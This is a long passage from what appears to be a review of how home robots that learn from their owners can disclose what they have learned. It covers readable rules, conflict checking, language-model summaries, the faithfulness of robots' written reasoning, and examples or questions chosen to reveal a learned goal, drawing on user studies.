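A more recent planned study comes closer to testing the argument. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues plan to have people who care for older adults teach household tasks to a pair of robot arms in a realistic home at Georgia Tech. The participants will have no background in robotics or computer science. The researchers will compare how well each person thinks the robot performs with how well it actually does. Participants will be split into two groups, and both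 will get feedback on what they have taught, but only one will have an extra training visit beforehand. The study will therefore show whether the training improves people's judgement of the robot, but it can't isolate the effect of the feedback.

### Authority over one's own home

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Pattie Maes and Ben Shneiderman disagreed about how much software should do on its own. Maes favoured agents that learn a user's habits and preferences and gradually take over work, as a personal assistant would. Shneiderman objected that such agents take control away from people and make computers unpredictable. He wanted interfaces that users operate directly, with predictable results.

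Dautenhahn (2004), in *Robots We Like to Live With?!*, applied the dispute to robots, asking whether people want a machine under their total direct control or one with its own agenda that they can train but never fully control. She saw a continuum of designs between the two, with different points suited to different uses. She favoured learning for companion robots because people differ too much for one robot to suit them all. Her model was a puppy that learns the rules of the house from the family it lives with.

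Disclosure makes the choice less stark. Ada's robot could bring the tray without being asked, as Maes would want, and still give her a list of its learned plans to inspect and change. This would answer only part of Shneiderman's objection, because the robot would still act without her approving each step.

The Nest was a compromise of this sort, and some of its owners still felt overruled. The man with the visiting daughter told Yang and Newman, "I feel like I've lost control over it." Another participant called the thermostat arrogant because it changed a temperature chosen for that evening. Both could look at the schedule whenever they liked, but they had no way to stop the thermostat from overriding their decisions. An owner would be in the same position if her robot showed her what it had learned but kept relearning what she had deleted.

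The argument from authority is about more than convenience:

1. People have the right to decide how things are done in their own homes, as long as they respect the rights of others there.
2. Learned plans settle some of these matters, such as when the robot enters the bedroom.
3. Nobody can accept or reject a plan that she doesn't know about.
4. Therefore, an owner has the right to find out what her robot has learned.

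No experiment can establish the first premise, but anyone who accepts it has a reason for disclosure that doesn't depend on the other three arguments. That reason applies even if the learned plan is safe and works well, because Ada may still not want a robot in her bedroom.

Many owners, however, don't want to supervise a robot. They buy one to have less to do, and leaving it alone is also a choice about how to run their home. Yang and Newman found that excitement about the Nest thermostat faded and that most participants paid less attention to the schedule once they had settled on one. They seldom wanted to understand the system unless something had gone wrong. *Five Weeks in the Robot House*, by Koay, Syrdal and colleagues, drew on trials in a domestic setting to recommend that a robot interrupt people as little as possible. Dautenhahn assumed that owners would put less time into a robot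 than into a dog, and proposed that trainers shape the robot's basic character before anyone takes it home.

But owners can have a right to know what a device has learned without being obliged to check. Many people ignore their bank statements until money goes missing, but they would still object if the bank stopped keeping them. Yang and Newman suggest adding small explanations to things people already do with a device, so that they understand it without setting time aside. They also suggest letting people flag an unusual input so that the device doesn't learn from it. The father could then have marked the cooler setting as an exception for his daughter's visit, although Yang and Newman warn that people may not always recognise an exception when they make one.

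This reply addresses the concern about authority but not the one about safety, since a list that Ada never opens won't keep her tablets away from her grandson. The robot must tell the owner about any lesson that could hurt someone, without waiting to be asked, even if the owner would rather be left alone. A list in the app is enough for harmless lessons, such as where the cups go.

Ada lives alone, so only her authority is at stake. In the Nest households, the main user was usually the person who had bought and installed the thermostat, and many of the other residents took little interest in its advanced features. One man set the schedule by hand so that the device wouldn't learn from his family, who he thought made the house unnecessarily hot or cold. If a robot showed only him what it had learned, he would find it easier to overrule them. The other residents live with the same learned plans,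 so by the same argument they have a claim to see them too.

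## Readable rules and automatic checks for conflicts

The most direct way to disclose what a robot learns is to store it as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this" and let the owner read them, because the robot acts on the same rules she sees. The University of Hertfordshire's teachMe, the rule editor that Saunders and colleagues tested in their sensor-fitted house, works this way. A user could read every rule she has entered and still be wrong about what the robot will do, even though entering the rules herself should make the system about as transparent as a learning robot can be.

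### Entering a rule

A teachMe user creates a rule on a laptop in four steps. Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, illustrate them with a rule about a kettle:

1. What: the user sends the robot to the kitchen entrance and presses "learn it". She then types a sentence for it to speak, "The kettle is on, are you making tea?", and presses the button again.
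2. When: she chooses the kind of condition, such as an event in the house or a diary entry. Here she picks the kitchen, and then the kettle.
3. Review: the screen shows the complete rule, and she can change it.
4. Adopt: she presses "make me do this from now on", and the rule joins the others in the robot's database.

The robot continually checks the conditions of all its rules. If the conditions of several rules are met at once, it runs the rule with the highest priority. Technicians can set priorities through a separate interface, but teachMe gives every new rule the same priority so that ordinary users don't have to think about priorities. The choice between rules of equal priority is arbitrary. In practice, the robot runs the first one its database returns, and the order can vary.

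TeachMe can also add to what the user enters. If Ada asks for a reminder to take her medicine at five, TeachMe creates two rules, linked by a marker in the robot's memory that means "reminder due". The first rule applies if it is five or later and the marker is on. The robot then goes to Ada, tells her it is time for her medicine and switches the marker off. The second rule switches the marker back on after midnight for the next day's reminder.

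Saunders and colleagues sensibly generate the second rule automatically to save users the trouble. But if the system is off from four until ten in the evening, both conditions of the first rule hold when it comes back on. Under the published template, the robot would announce at ten that it is time for the medicine. Ada probably thought she had asked for a reminder only at five.

A rule's condition can also leave out details. When a user has taught the system to recognise an activity such as preparing food, the program treats the activity as under way once its confidence exceeds 50%. The rule "if food is being prepared, come to the kitchen" doesn't show that threshold.

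In the first test of teachMe, 20 non-programmers gave it a mean score of 79.75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, on which 68 is about average. All 20 said it was useful to know what the robot could already do. Older participants gave lower scores, and Saunders and colleagues concluded that the system might suit carers and relatives better than older residents. In that case, residents would often live with a robot whose rules they had not read themselves.

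### When two rules clash

Even if each rule is clear, one can keep another from running, which Koay and colleagues call behaviour interference. Let P(b) be the set of conditions for behaviour b, all of which must hold before it can run, and let π(b) be its priority. If P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂), then b₁ needs nothing that b₂ doesn't also need, so b₁ is ready whenever b₂ is. Koay and colleagues define four kinds of clash:

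| | b₁ has higher priority: π(b₁) > π(b₂) | Equal priority: π(b₁) = π(b₂) |
|---|---|---|
| P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) | b₁ overrides b₂, which never runs | b₁ interferes with b₂, which might never run |
| P(b₂) ⊆ P(b₁) | b₁ potentially overrides b₂, which loses whenever b₁'s extra conditions also hold | b₁ potentially interferes with b₂, which may lose whenever b₁'s extra conditions also hold |

In their main example, the robot already has the rule "if the fridge door is open, go to the kitchen", with priority 30. Someone adds a second rule, with priority 10, that tells the robot to drive to the sofa and announce that the fridge is open if the fridge is open and the sofa is occupied. The kitchen rule's only condition is also a condition of the sofa rule, so the kitchen rule applies whenever the sofa rule does. Because the kitchen rule has higher priority, it always overrides the sofa rule, and the robot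 never makes the announcement.

If both rules instead have priority 10, the robot goes to the kitchen when the fridge is open and the sofa is empty, because only the kitchen rule is ready. If someone is also on the sofa, both rules are ready and the robot might follow either, so the kitchen rule interferes with the sofa rule. This may be harder for an owner to understand than a rule that never works, because the robot could come to the sofa on Monday and not on Tuesday although nothing in the room has changed.

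If the priorities were reversed, with 30 for the sofa rule and 10 for the kitchen rule, the sofa rule would potentially override the kitchen rule. The robot would go to the sofa if someone was there and to the kitchen otherwise, which is probably what the user wanted. Any general rule with a higher-priority exception has this form, so a program that reports every potential override will also warn people about rules that work as intended.

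Koay and colleagues built these definitions into a program called the Behaviour Checker. When a user adopts a new rule, the checker compares it with all the existing ones in less than a second. If it finds a clash, the screen shows the two behaviours and the conditions they share. The user can change a rule, delete one or ignore the warning. To avoid overwhelming people, the checker shows only one conflicting rule at a time and only the most serious type of clash.

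### Testing the checker with users

Koay and colleagues tested the checker with 20 people aged 26 to 69, eight of whom had programmed robots before. Each participant put on a white coat and played a new technician at an invented company, setting up a robot for an older woman named Ethel. The instructions contained two deliberate clashes between rules of equal priority:

- The robot was to go to the kitchen with its tray raised when the kettle was on. It was also to ask "Are you making tea?" and go to the sofa when the kettle was on.
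- The robot was to go to the kitchen with its tray raised when the fridge was open. It was also to announce that the fridge was open.

The first clash came up in the first part of the session and the second in the second part. Ten participants had the checker on for the first part only, and the other ten for the second part only. All twenty tried out their rules on the real robot in both parts. Without the checker, they found out about a clash when the robot failed to do what they had taught it. They filled in a questionnaire after each part.

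| Average rating | With checker | Without checker | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability of the teaching system (0–100) | 80.12 | 78.38 | No |
| Helped me resolve inconsistencies in the instructions (1–5) | 4.0 | 3.3 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Helped me understand how behaviours can interfere (1–5) | 4.45 | 3.8 | Yes (p < 0.05) |

The warnings seem to have helped without making the system noticeably harder to use. With the checker, 19 of the 20 participants said the system had probably or definitely helped them understand interference, compared with 14 without it. However, more than half gave the same answer in both conditions, both to this question and to the one about inconsistencies, so the average gains came from a minority of participants.

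These are people's own reports from a single session. Koay and colleagues did not publish how many clashes participants resolved, or test whether participants could predict what the robot would do with a new set of rules. People's ratings can differ from how well they understand a system. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about software agents more accurately with a new type of summary of how the agents work together, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it.

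Koay and colleagues found no significant effect of technical background, which is encouraging. But they compared eight people who had programmed robots with twelve who had not, and groups that small could easily miss a moderate difference. The participants were also following written instructions for someone else's home. An owner who adds one rule in March and another in October may have forgotten the first, so a warning might help her more than it helped the participants.

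### Clashes the checker misses

The participants' rules contained a third clash that the definitions don't cover. One rule sends the robot to the kitchen when the fridge is open, and another with the same priority sends it to the sofa when Ethel is sitting there. If both conditions hold, the robot could go to either place. Under the published definitions, the checker would not report this clash because neither rule's conditions include the other's.

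It also can't detect that two differently worded conditions are related, for example that any time between ten and eleven is in the morning. It handles only conditions joined by "and", with no "or" or "not". Koay and colleagues list both limits as future work.

A more thorough method, model checking, examines every state that a model of the system can reach. It could test whether a rule will ever run once its conditions hold. The Hertfordshire researchers already had a tool that translated the house's rules into input for a model checker, but they set the method aside because they thought its results would be too hard to explain to users. That is reasonable, because a warning that an owner can't understand won't help her fix anything. But she may take the absence of a warning as proof that her rules work together.

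Model checking can find rules that block each other, but it cannot show Ada whether she has the right rule. "At eight, take the tray to the sofa" causes no conflict if no other rule applies at eight, and only someone who knows about the grandson can see what is wrong with it.

### Rules written by language models

With teachMe, the owner has to put the rule into words herself, but a language model can write it for her from examples. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, a robot that picks things up off the floor and puts them away. The user types a few examples: yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, dark purple shirts and black shirts go in the closet. The model summarises them as the rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet. To place a new object, the system gives the model this rule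 without the original examples.

The summary therefore controls the robot's behaviour, and the owner can read it. One can check whether a text controls a robot or merely describes it by changing only the text and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. Wu and colleagues in effect did this on a text-based test with 96 scenarios. With the model's own summaries, the system chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects. The figure rose to 97.5% when they substituted summaries written by a person.

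The model's summaries can also lose part of what the user taught. Using them, the system misplaced about 8% of the objects whose places the user had already given, compared with about 3% when a person wrote the summary. This is a good reason to show the owner the summary, since she might well notice such a mistake if she compared it with her own examples.

An owner would also need to know how the robot interprets the words. Wu and colleagues noticed that the phrase "white socks" could match almost anything white, so a rule that puts white socks in the drawer could also send a white napkin there, which an owner reading the rule would not expect. On the real robot, the model picked the right place for every object that the overhead camera located, but the robot put away only 85% of objects correctly because of failures in the camera, the program that recognises objects and the arm.

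Newer systems write rules from conversation. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model asks the user about life at home, then writes a numbered list of the user's preferences. Its instructions call for clear directives, such as "Always serve drinks cold, never hot". These are easy to read, but they may turn a usual preference into an absolute rule. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) turns comments from people with paralysis into decision trees, which choose an action by working through a series of questions. In a study with ten people, giving feedback this way took less physical and mental effort than a traditional method of teaching preferences. The reduced effort is valuable, but it doesn't show that users understand the trees.

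Language models can store skills in a similar way. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot-learning methods, compares several things researchers call "skills" and finds that only those stored as code can be inspected, adapted and combined. But most owners can't read code, so they can't inspect these skills themselves.

Woods and Seifi (2026), in *SkillComposer*, address this by adding descriptions. Their system, which so far runs only in simulation, writes programs from a user's requests and saves recurring sequences of actions as new skills. A separate language model gives each skill a name, such as "hand_object_to_user", and a description. The code determines what a skill does, but the name and description influence whether the model that writes later programs uses it. If the description is wrong, the robot may use the skill at the wrong time, and an owner who reads the description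 will be misled.

Woods and Seifi did not test whether the descriptions match the code. They compared SkillComposer with a simpler system in a study of 12 people with little or no experience of robotics or programming. Eleven preferred SkillComposer, mostly because it handled complicated requests with fewer prompts. Participants also rated how predictable each system was, but the difference was not statistically significant. SkillComposer works out its set of skills again after every successful request, so a list someone read yesterday may be out of date.

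*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) also saves skills as code and tells the language model never to name a particular object in them. A skill the robot learned by lifting a bowl becomes a skill for lifting any object it is given. This makes the skill more useful, but an owner who remembers teaching the robot to lift a bowl may not realise that it will now try the same movement on a vase.

*HexaShell* (2026) stores each skill as about a page of written guidance covering the steps that worked, common failures and how to tell when the task is done. Only three of its 205 skills contain any code. An AI agent drafts each page from records of earlier attempts and marks the evidence for every claim, and a person reviews the draft. This would be a good model for a household robot, although reviewing 205 pages is a lot to ask of an owner. The guidance also leaves more to interpretation than a program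 does, because the agent controlling the robot must decide how to apply it.

### Does the text match the behaviour?

If a robot stores what it has learned in a neural network, someone can still summarize it in writing. *From Actions to Words* (2025) does this for software agents that have finished training. Editing such a summary would not change the agent. The summary may be accurate, but an owner would need separate evidence of that.

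Some robot models write out their reasoning before they act, which looks more like a rule that drives behaviour. *Do What You Say* (2025) concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Developers train the model to write a plan and then act on it, and the system checks that the actions match the plan while the robot is running. This check would catch a robot that wrote "take the tray to the bedroom" but headed for the sofa.

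But a plan can match an action without causing it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves a robot's performance from what they call faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot actually chose its action.

Suppose Ada's robot writes: "Someone is on the sofa. Ada usually sits there at eight. I will take the tray to the sofa." It then does so, and the explanation matches the action. But the network may have learned to go to the sofa at eight whether or not anyone is there, and may have produced the explanation without using it to choose the action. A researcher could test this by changing only the text, to "Ada is in the bedroom." If the robot acts on the text, it should now go to the bedroom. The researcher could also run the robot with nobody on the sofa and see whether both the text and the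 action change.

Foutter and colleagues tested a self-driving car model on 200 examples before and after a further round of training that rewarded better driving. The later version often drove better even when its written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. This suggests that the reasoning was only loosely connected to the driving.

They then trained a second model to check whether the reasoning matched the scene, its steps were consistent with one another and the car's path matched the reasoning. Using its scores as a reward raised consistency by 4% compared with one other training method and 18% compared with another. The new model also responded 1.6 times as strongly as an existing one to artificially altered scenes, such as one with an obstacle removed. This is some evidence that training can make written reasoning more faithful. But as Foutter and colleagues point out, a model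 can pass every consistency check and still choose its actions without using the text.

The evidence is therefore strongest for systems like TidyBot, where the robot uses only the text to decide where an object belongs. For a home robot controlled by a neural network, fluent explanations are weak evidence that the owner knows what the robot has learned. The manufacturer should have to show that changing the explanation, or the situation it refers to, changes what the robot does.

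### Preferences that are hard to put into words

Some lessons don't fit into a readable rule. Ada may want the robot to grip her glass firmly enough not to drop it but gently enough not to crack it. She can't tell from the rule "Hold the glass gently" how hard the robot will squeeze. A rule could include a number, as HexaShell's pages do for grasp heights and gripper openings, but few owners would know what force is right for a thin glass.

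In *TacStyle*, Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a simulated robot arm that wiped a table at five heights, pressing harder the lower it went. They had a language model describe the wiping styles. It used the phrase "moderate contact" in its descriptions of two heights, so a reader could not tell which one the robot would use.

They solved this by storing the style as a single number on a scale from the gentlest wipe to the firmest. When the user asks for a bit more pressure, a language model moves the number by about 10–20% of the range, and the robot acts on the new value. In the simulation and in a test with a real arm folding a T-shirt, this produced the requested style more accurately than a method that used words directly, when both had descriptions of only the two extremes. However, another language model wrote the test requests, so the results don't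 show how well the method works with real users. The method also covers only one quality at a time, so a request to wipe firmly but slowly would need two scales.

Tests of personalised robots can leave such preferences out. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for robots that adapt to their users, includes only preferences that can be expressed in language. A robot could do well on it and still hold a glass too tightly. An app could show Ada a slider for force, from "gentlest" to "firmest", but she would have to watch the robot pick up a glass to know what the middle setting meant.

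## Examples and questions that reveal a learned goal

When no readable rule states what a robot has learned, its owner can still work it out by watching, provided she sees the robot in the right situation. A learned reward function often has the form

R = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …

Each feature f measures something about the robot's behaviour, such as how high it carries a plate, and each weight θ sets how much that feature counts. Very different weights often lead to the same behaviour, as with Ada's three lessons. On an empty motorway, a cautious self-driving car and an aggressive one both stay in lane at the speed limit.

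Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, proposed that the robot pick the revealing situations itself. It treats the person watching as someone who has several candidate goals in mind and updates her belief in each by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) · P(goal).

The robot searches for the situation where its behaviour would do most to convince its owner of its actual goal. It shows her that situation, looks for the next one, and stops after ten examples or when another would no longer help.

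### Choosing an evening to show Ada

Suppose Ada thinks the three lessons about her medicine tray are equally likely. At eight, the robot can go to the kitchen, go to the sofa or stay where it is. Under each lesson, she gives the predicted act a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.05, to allow for misreadings. The robot has learned "go to whoever sits on the sofa". The table shows what she would believe after watching the robot on one evening.

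| Evening | What the robot does | "Go to Ada" | "Go to the sofa" | "Go to whoever sits on the sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada is on the sofa | Goes to the sofa | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Ada is in the kitchen, her grandson is on the sofa | Goes to the sofa | 3% | 49% | 49% |
| Ada is in the kitchen, the sofa is empty | Stays where it is | 5% | 5% | 90% |

She learns nothing new from the first evening, just as she learned nothing new from the two weeks before it. On the last evening, when the sofa is empty, each lesson predicts a different act, and her belief in the right lesson rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.9. The robot would therefore show her that evening, either by acting it out or in an animation.

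The robot searches for situations itself and can go through thousands that would never occur to the owner, who has to think of them herself when she asks "what would you do if…?" questions.

### An experiment with a simulated car

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated self-driving car with a reward function of five features, including its distance to another car. The program could choose examples from 21,216 traffic situations. When the program modeled the observer as a perfect reasoner, who rejects every reward function that would not have produced exactly the path she saw, it needed only one example. Real people can't see such small differences between paths, so the researchers also tried models of a less exact observer. In these models, she either rules out a reward function or doubts it when its best path is far enough from the one she saw.

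The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each participant watched the examples chosen under one model, then looked at six new traffic situations and picked the path the car would take from four options. The score was the participant's confidence, from 1 to 7, counted as negative if the answer was wrong.

The most successful model assumed that people compare paths by eye and discard candidates whose paths look too different. Its examples led to better scores than the single example chosen for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025), but most of the other approximate models made little difference. Another 28 people watched eight randomly chosen situations, and the best model's advantage over this random selection was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

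One reason was that one-sided examples misled people. Participants who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged in front. They did worse on such tests than people who had seen neither. The researchers then made the program include an example of every driving strategy, and the best model's examples did beat random ones (p = 0.049). Random examples that covered every strategy did not beat purely random ones (p = 0.159). The first result is weak evidence that the method works, because it is so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and came after several comparisons. The researchers also concluded that their model did not fully capture how people extrapolate.

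The finding about one-sided examples matters for Ada. If she sees the robot wait beside an empty sofa, she may well conclude that it is waiting for her. This fourth possible lesson, "go to Ada, but only when she is on the sofa", predicts the same behaviour as the true one. If she considers all four lessons equally likely at first, seeing the evening with the empty sofa raises her belief in the true lesson to only 47%, equal to her belief in the harmless fourth lesson. She also needs to see the evening with her grandson on the sofa, which raises her belief in the true lesson to 90%. The robot should show her that evening in an animation, or act it out with an empty tray.

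### How people draw conclusions from examples

The method assumes that owners infer goals from behaviour. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compared this with imitation, a simpler process in which people expect the system to act in new situations as they have seen it act before, without working out its goal. In simulations, examples chosen for one kind of reasoner gave worse results with the other. In a study with human participants, they found that people reason differently in different contexts, and that matching the examples to this reasoning can improve people's predictions of what the system will do. A designer who assumes that every owner infers goals will therefore choose poor examples for some owners and some tasks.

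What people learn from an example also depends on what they expected to see instead. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a robot takes a two-step detour around some mud. If a person expected it to drive straight through, she learns from the detour that it avoids mud. A standard algorithm instead compares the robot's path with alternatives that each depart from it by a single step, so it can overestimate or underestimate how much she learns. Similarly, if Ada never considered that a robot might serve an empty sofa, she won't see a trip to the kitchen as evidence against that possibility.

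*Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) suggests that the robot should work out how each person learns by estimating how likely each of several learning strategies is and updating those estimates as it teaches. The paper tests this only in simulation, and in the simplest version the robot can observe exactly what the person believes after each example. A real robot would have to ask, for instance by describing an evening Ada hasn't seen and having her predict where the tray will go. It could then choose its next example to correct any mistake.

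### When the true lesson is not among the candidates

Bayes' rule compares the candidate lessons only with one another. Suppose the robot has learned the harmless fourth lesson, but Ada has thought of only the first three. She sees it stay put when the sofa is empty, and her belief in "go to whoever sits on the sofa" rises to 90%. Then she sees it stay put when her grandson is on the sofa. This contradicts that lesson, but it contradicts the other two equally, because under all three, the robot should have gone to the kitchen or the sofa. Each lesson gives the behaviour a probability of 0.05, so her belief in the wrong lesson stays at 90%.

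A real person might be surprised at this point and think of a new explanation. The robot's model of her can't do that, so the robot would keep choosing examples to suit beliefs she no longer holds. Designers could add a check for behaviour that is unlikely under every candidate explanation, which is a sign that the list is incomplete.

The gap can also be in the robot's model of the owner. If the robot's list of goals she might consider doesn't include the one it has learned, it can't choose examples that raise her belief in that goal. A paper on summarising policies in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) points out that earlier methods require the true reward function or policy to be on the list, and that the computation grows in proportion to the list's length. It proposes an algorithm that estimates the person's belief about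 the reward function without such a list.

This helps people learn how much weight a robot gives each feature, but not necessarily which features it uses. Huang and colleagues assumed that people know which features matter. If Ada's robot detects a person on the sofa through a pressure pad, it would also bring the tray to a heavy shopping bag left there. She could watch many examples without realizing that the robot was responding to pressure on the sofa, and a sentence about the pad would help her more than another evening's demonstration.

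### Situations in which the choice matters most

Instead of modelling what the owner believes, a robot can select situations by how much depends on its action. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a situation critical if acting at random there would turn out much worse than acting well. Let Q(s, a) be the robot's own estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Then s is critical if

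max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

where the maximum and average are over all available actions and t is a threshold that the designer sets.

Suppose Ada's robot can pass a chair in the hall on the left or the right, and it values these actions at 10 and 9.8. The best value is only 0.1 above the average, so the choice hardly matters. At eight o'clock, the robot values going to the sofa at 10 and each of its other two actions at 1. The average is 4, so the difference is 6. If a situation counts as critical when the difference is above a threshold of 1, only the second situation is critical.

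Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to errors, using the video game Pong and 72 online participants. Most saw a small set of critical situations with at most one error, and the rest learned only that the program won 95% of its games. People who saw the program make a wrong move trusted it significantly less than those who saw a correct set, but leaving out a situation that belonged in the set did not significantly reduce trust. Ada would probably react if she saw the robot hand the tray to a child, but she would be much less likely to notice that no example showed the robot checking who was on the sofa.

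In the main study, 60 people judged two neural networks that steered a simulated car, one trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often (once every 700 and 640 time steps), but the less trained one failed in some simple traffic situations. A third of the participants saw ten critical situations for each network, a third saw a minute of driving, and a third saw random situations.

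Participants then said how likely they would be to take control in a series of new situations. Those who had seen critical situations were significantly more likely to take control from the worse driver than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups made no such distinction. Their trust ratings also leaned towards the better driver, though not significantly. However, this group was less inclined than the others to take control from either car, so the examples also made them more willing to rely on a driver with known faults.

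The robot supplies both the values and the selection, which creates a problem in a home. To avoid showing ten near-identical situations, the researchers sorted the most critical ones into ten groups, based on the network's internal features, and showed one from each. If Ada's robot can't tell her from her grandson, an evening with her on the sofa and an evening with him there would fall into the same group. She might then see only the evening when nothing goes wrong.

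### Questions that show what the robot knows

A robot can also reveal its goal while still inferring it from a person's choices between two behaviours. It usually asks the person to compare the pair from which it will learn the most.

Such questions can mislead the person answering. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot arm that puts away dishes. It has already learned that it should stack them, but not how high above the table to carry them. The most informative question may show one low path that ends in a neat stack and one high path that doesn't stack the dishes. The answer tells the robot how high to carry them, but the person now thinks the robot is unsure about stacking too.

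They describe what the robot has learned as z, a list of the average value of each feature in the behaviour it would now choose and how much that value varies. For a question Q, they calculate the same averages and variations across the behaviours it shows. The model then assumes that people expect questions to resemble what the robot has learned:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(average, variation in Q) − z‖²).

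In one example, the robot's stacking error is 0 with no variation, and its carrying height averages 0.5 with a variation of 0.3. A question that shows two neat stacks, carried at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, matches these values exactly and gets a weight of 1. If the higher path also misses the stack by a distance of 1, the weight falls to exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The first question therefore shows the person more accurately what the robot has learned.

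A question chosen only to reveal what the robot has learned may teach the robot nothing. For example, it could show two paths that both rise and fall but have the same average height. Habibian and colleagues therefore score each question by adding together how much it would teach the robot and how much it would reveal to the person, with an adjustable weight on each. They prove that if a person's preferences are fixed and her answers are consistent, the questions shift over time from gathering information to revealing what the robot has learned, because the robot has less left to ask.

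In an online survey, 50 people watched such questions and correctly identified which of three preferences the robot was unsure about. Two studies with a real robot arm followed, each with ten people. In the first, the robot learned as well, or nearly so, from the combined questions as from purely informative ones, and participants found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing.

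The second study tested what people could do with this knowledge. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Participants who answered the combined questions recognised that it hadn't learned this but had learned the other two preferences, while those who answered purely informative questions were unsure about all three. In another task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. They stopped after about six of the combined questions, but with the purely informative ones they answered all twelve and never felt confident enough to stop.

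This is the section's most direct evidence that showing people a learned goal helps them spot a wrong or missing lesson, but it comes from ten participants, with an average age of 25, doing simple tasks in a single session. Some participants in these studies were also unsure how to answer when each option got a different thing right. A household robot might also learn many more than three preferences.

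In newer studies, robots use words as well as behaviour to show what they have learned or still need to learn. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm asks people for demonstrations in one of three ways: with no explanation, after acting out what it has learned so far, or after saying which feature it is uncertain about. The study measures how well the robot learns from the demonstrations that follow. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a similar test in which people choose between two behaviours, with or without an explanation of what the robot needs to find out. Both studies start from the expectation that an explanation leads to better teaching. However, an explanation could improve teaching without helping the teacher predict the robot afterwards.

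### Questions about household objects

A household robot can learn some simple things by asking directly, such as whose cup is whose. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which smart glasses share the wearer's view with a robot. When the wearer handles an object, a language model identifies personal facts that would change how the robot helps with it later, excluding those already in its memory. It scores each remaining fact from 0 to 2 on both relevance to what the wearer is doing and usefulness, then multiplies the two scores. If someone is drinking from a cup, the robot might ask what she usually drinks from it.

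Multiplying the scores keeps questions relevant, but it can also delay an important question indefinitely. "Who may have these tablets?" would score 2 for usefulness and 0 for relevance while Ada drinks her tea, so the robot would not ask it then.

Hu and colleagues tested the system with 18 people aged 19 to 33, who tidied away everyday objects in a laboratory furnished as a home. Each participant tried three ways of teaching.

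| Average rating (1–7, higher is worse) | Person decides what to teach | Robot asks after tidying | Robot asks during tidying | Significant difference overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of tracking what the robot still lacked | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 | Yes |
| Need to recall how they had handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 | Yes |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 | No |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 | No |

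Eleven of the 18 participants liked it best when the robot asked questions while tidying. One participant didn't realise that the robot needed information about how they used a laptop until it asked about the laptop. The questions showed people some of the information the robot lacked, so they didn't have to guess.

The robot's questions were less good at showing what it did know. After an answer, the robot said it had remembered the answer, and one participant objected, "What did you remember? I don't know what you remembered." Another couldn't tell whether the robot had overlooked the facts it hadn't asked about or didn't need them. Hu and colleagues did not measure whether the stored facts were accurate or whether participants knew what the robot had stored. They recommend that the robot confirm each fact, including the object it concerns and any qualification, such as "usually".

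The dish-stacking robot showed what it knew by keeping that part the same in both options. A robot could also do this with a spoken question, such as "I know this is your cup and that your grandson may use it. What do you usually drink from it?" If the robot is wrong that her grandson may use the cup, Ada can correct it before she answers.

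## Previews, augmented reality and signals from the robot's body

After teaching a robot a skill by demonstration, people usually check what it learned by having it perform the skill. The robot can do this with its real body, or an AR headset can show a virtual copy of the robot moving in the real room. During teaching, the robot can also signal what it has understood through its gaze, a sound or a touch on the wrist.

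| Channel | What it conveys | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on the real robot | What the robot does in this scene, including slips and spills | After a demonstration | What it would do in other scenes |
| Rehearsal in AR | The movement the robot would make, sometimes for several objects at once | After a demonstration, before the real robot moves | Physical mishaps, such as a failed grip |
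| Gaze or gesture | What the robot expects to happen next | During teaching | The rule behind the expectation |
| Touch | A simple alert, for instance that the robot is unsure | During teaching | What it is unsure about |
| Sound | An alert, or a sentence about the lesson | During or after teaching | The exact movement |

A preview shows what the policy does in one situation, π(s) for a single s, but a skill covers many situations. A replay with Ada on the sofa would fit all three lessons about her tray, so she would have to preview an evening when she is elsewhere. With the real robot, she would have to put her grandson on the sofa and let the robot set off with the tray. An AR preview could show the same evening with a virtual grandson and no tablets, provided the software can predict what the robot would do with him there.

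### AR and written feedback compared with replay

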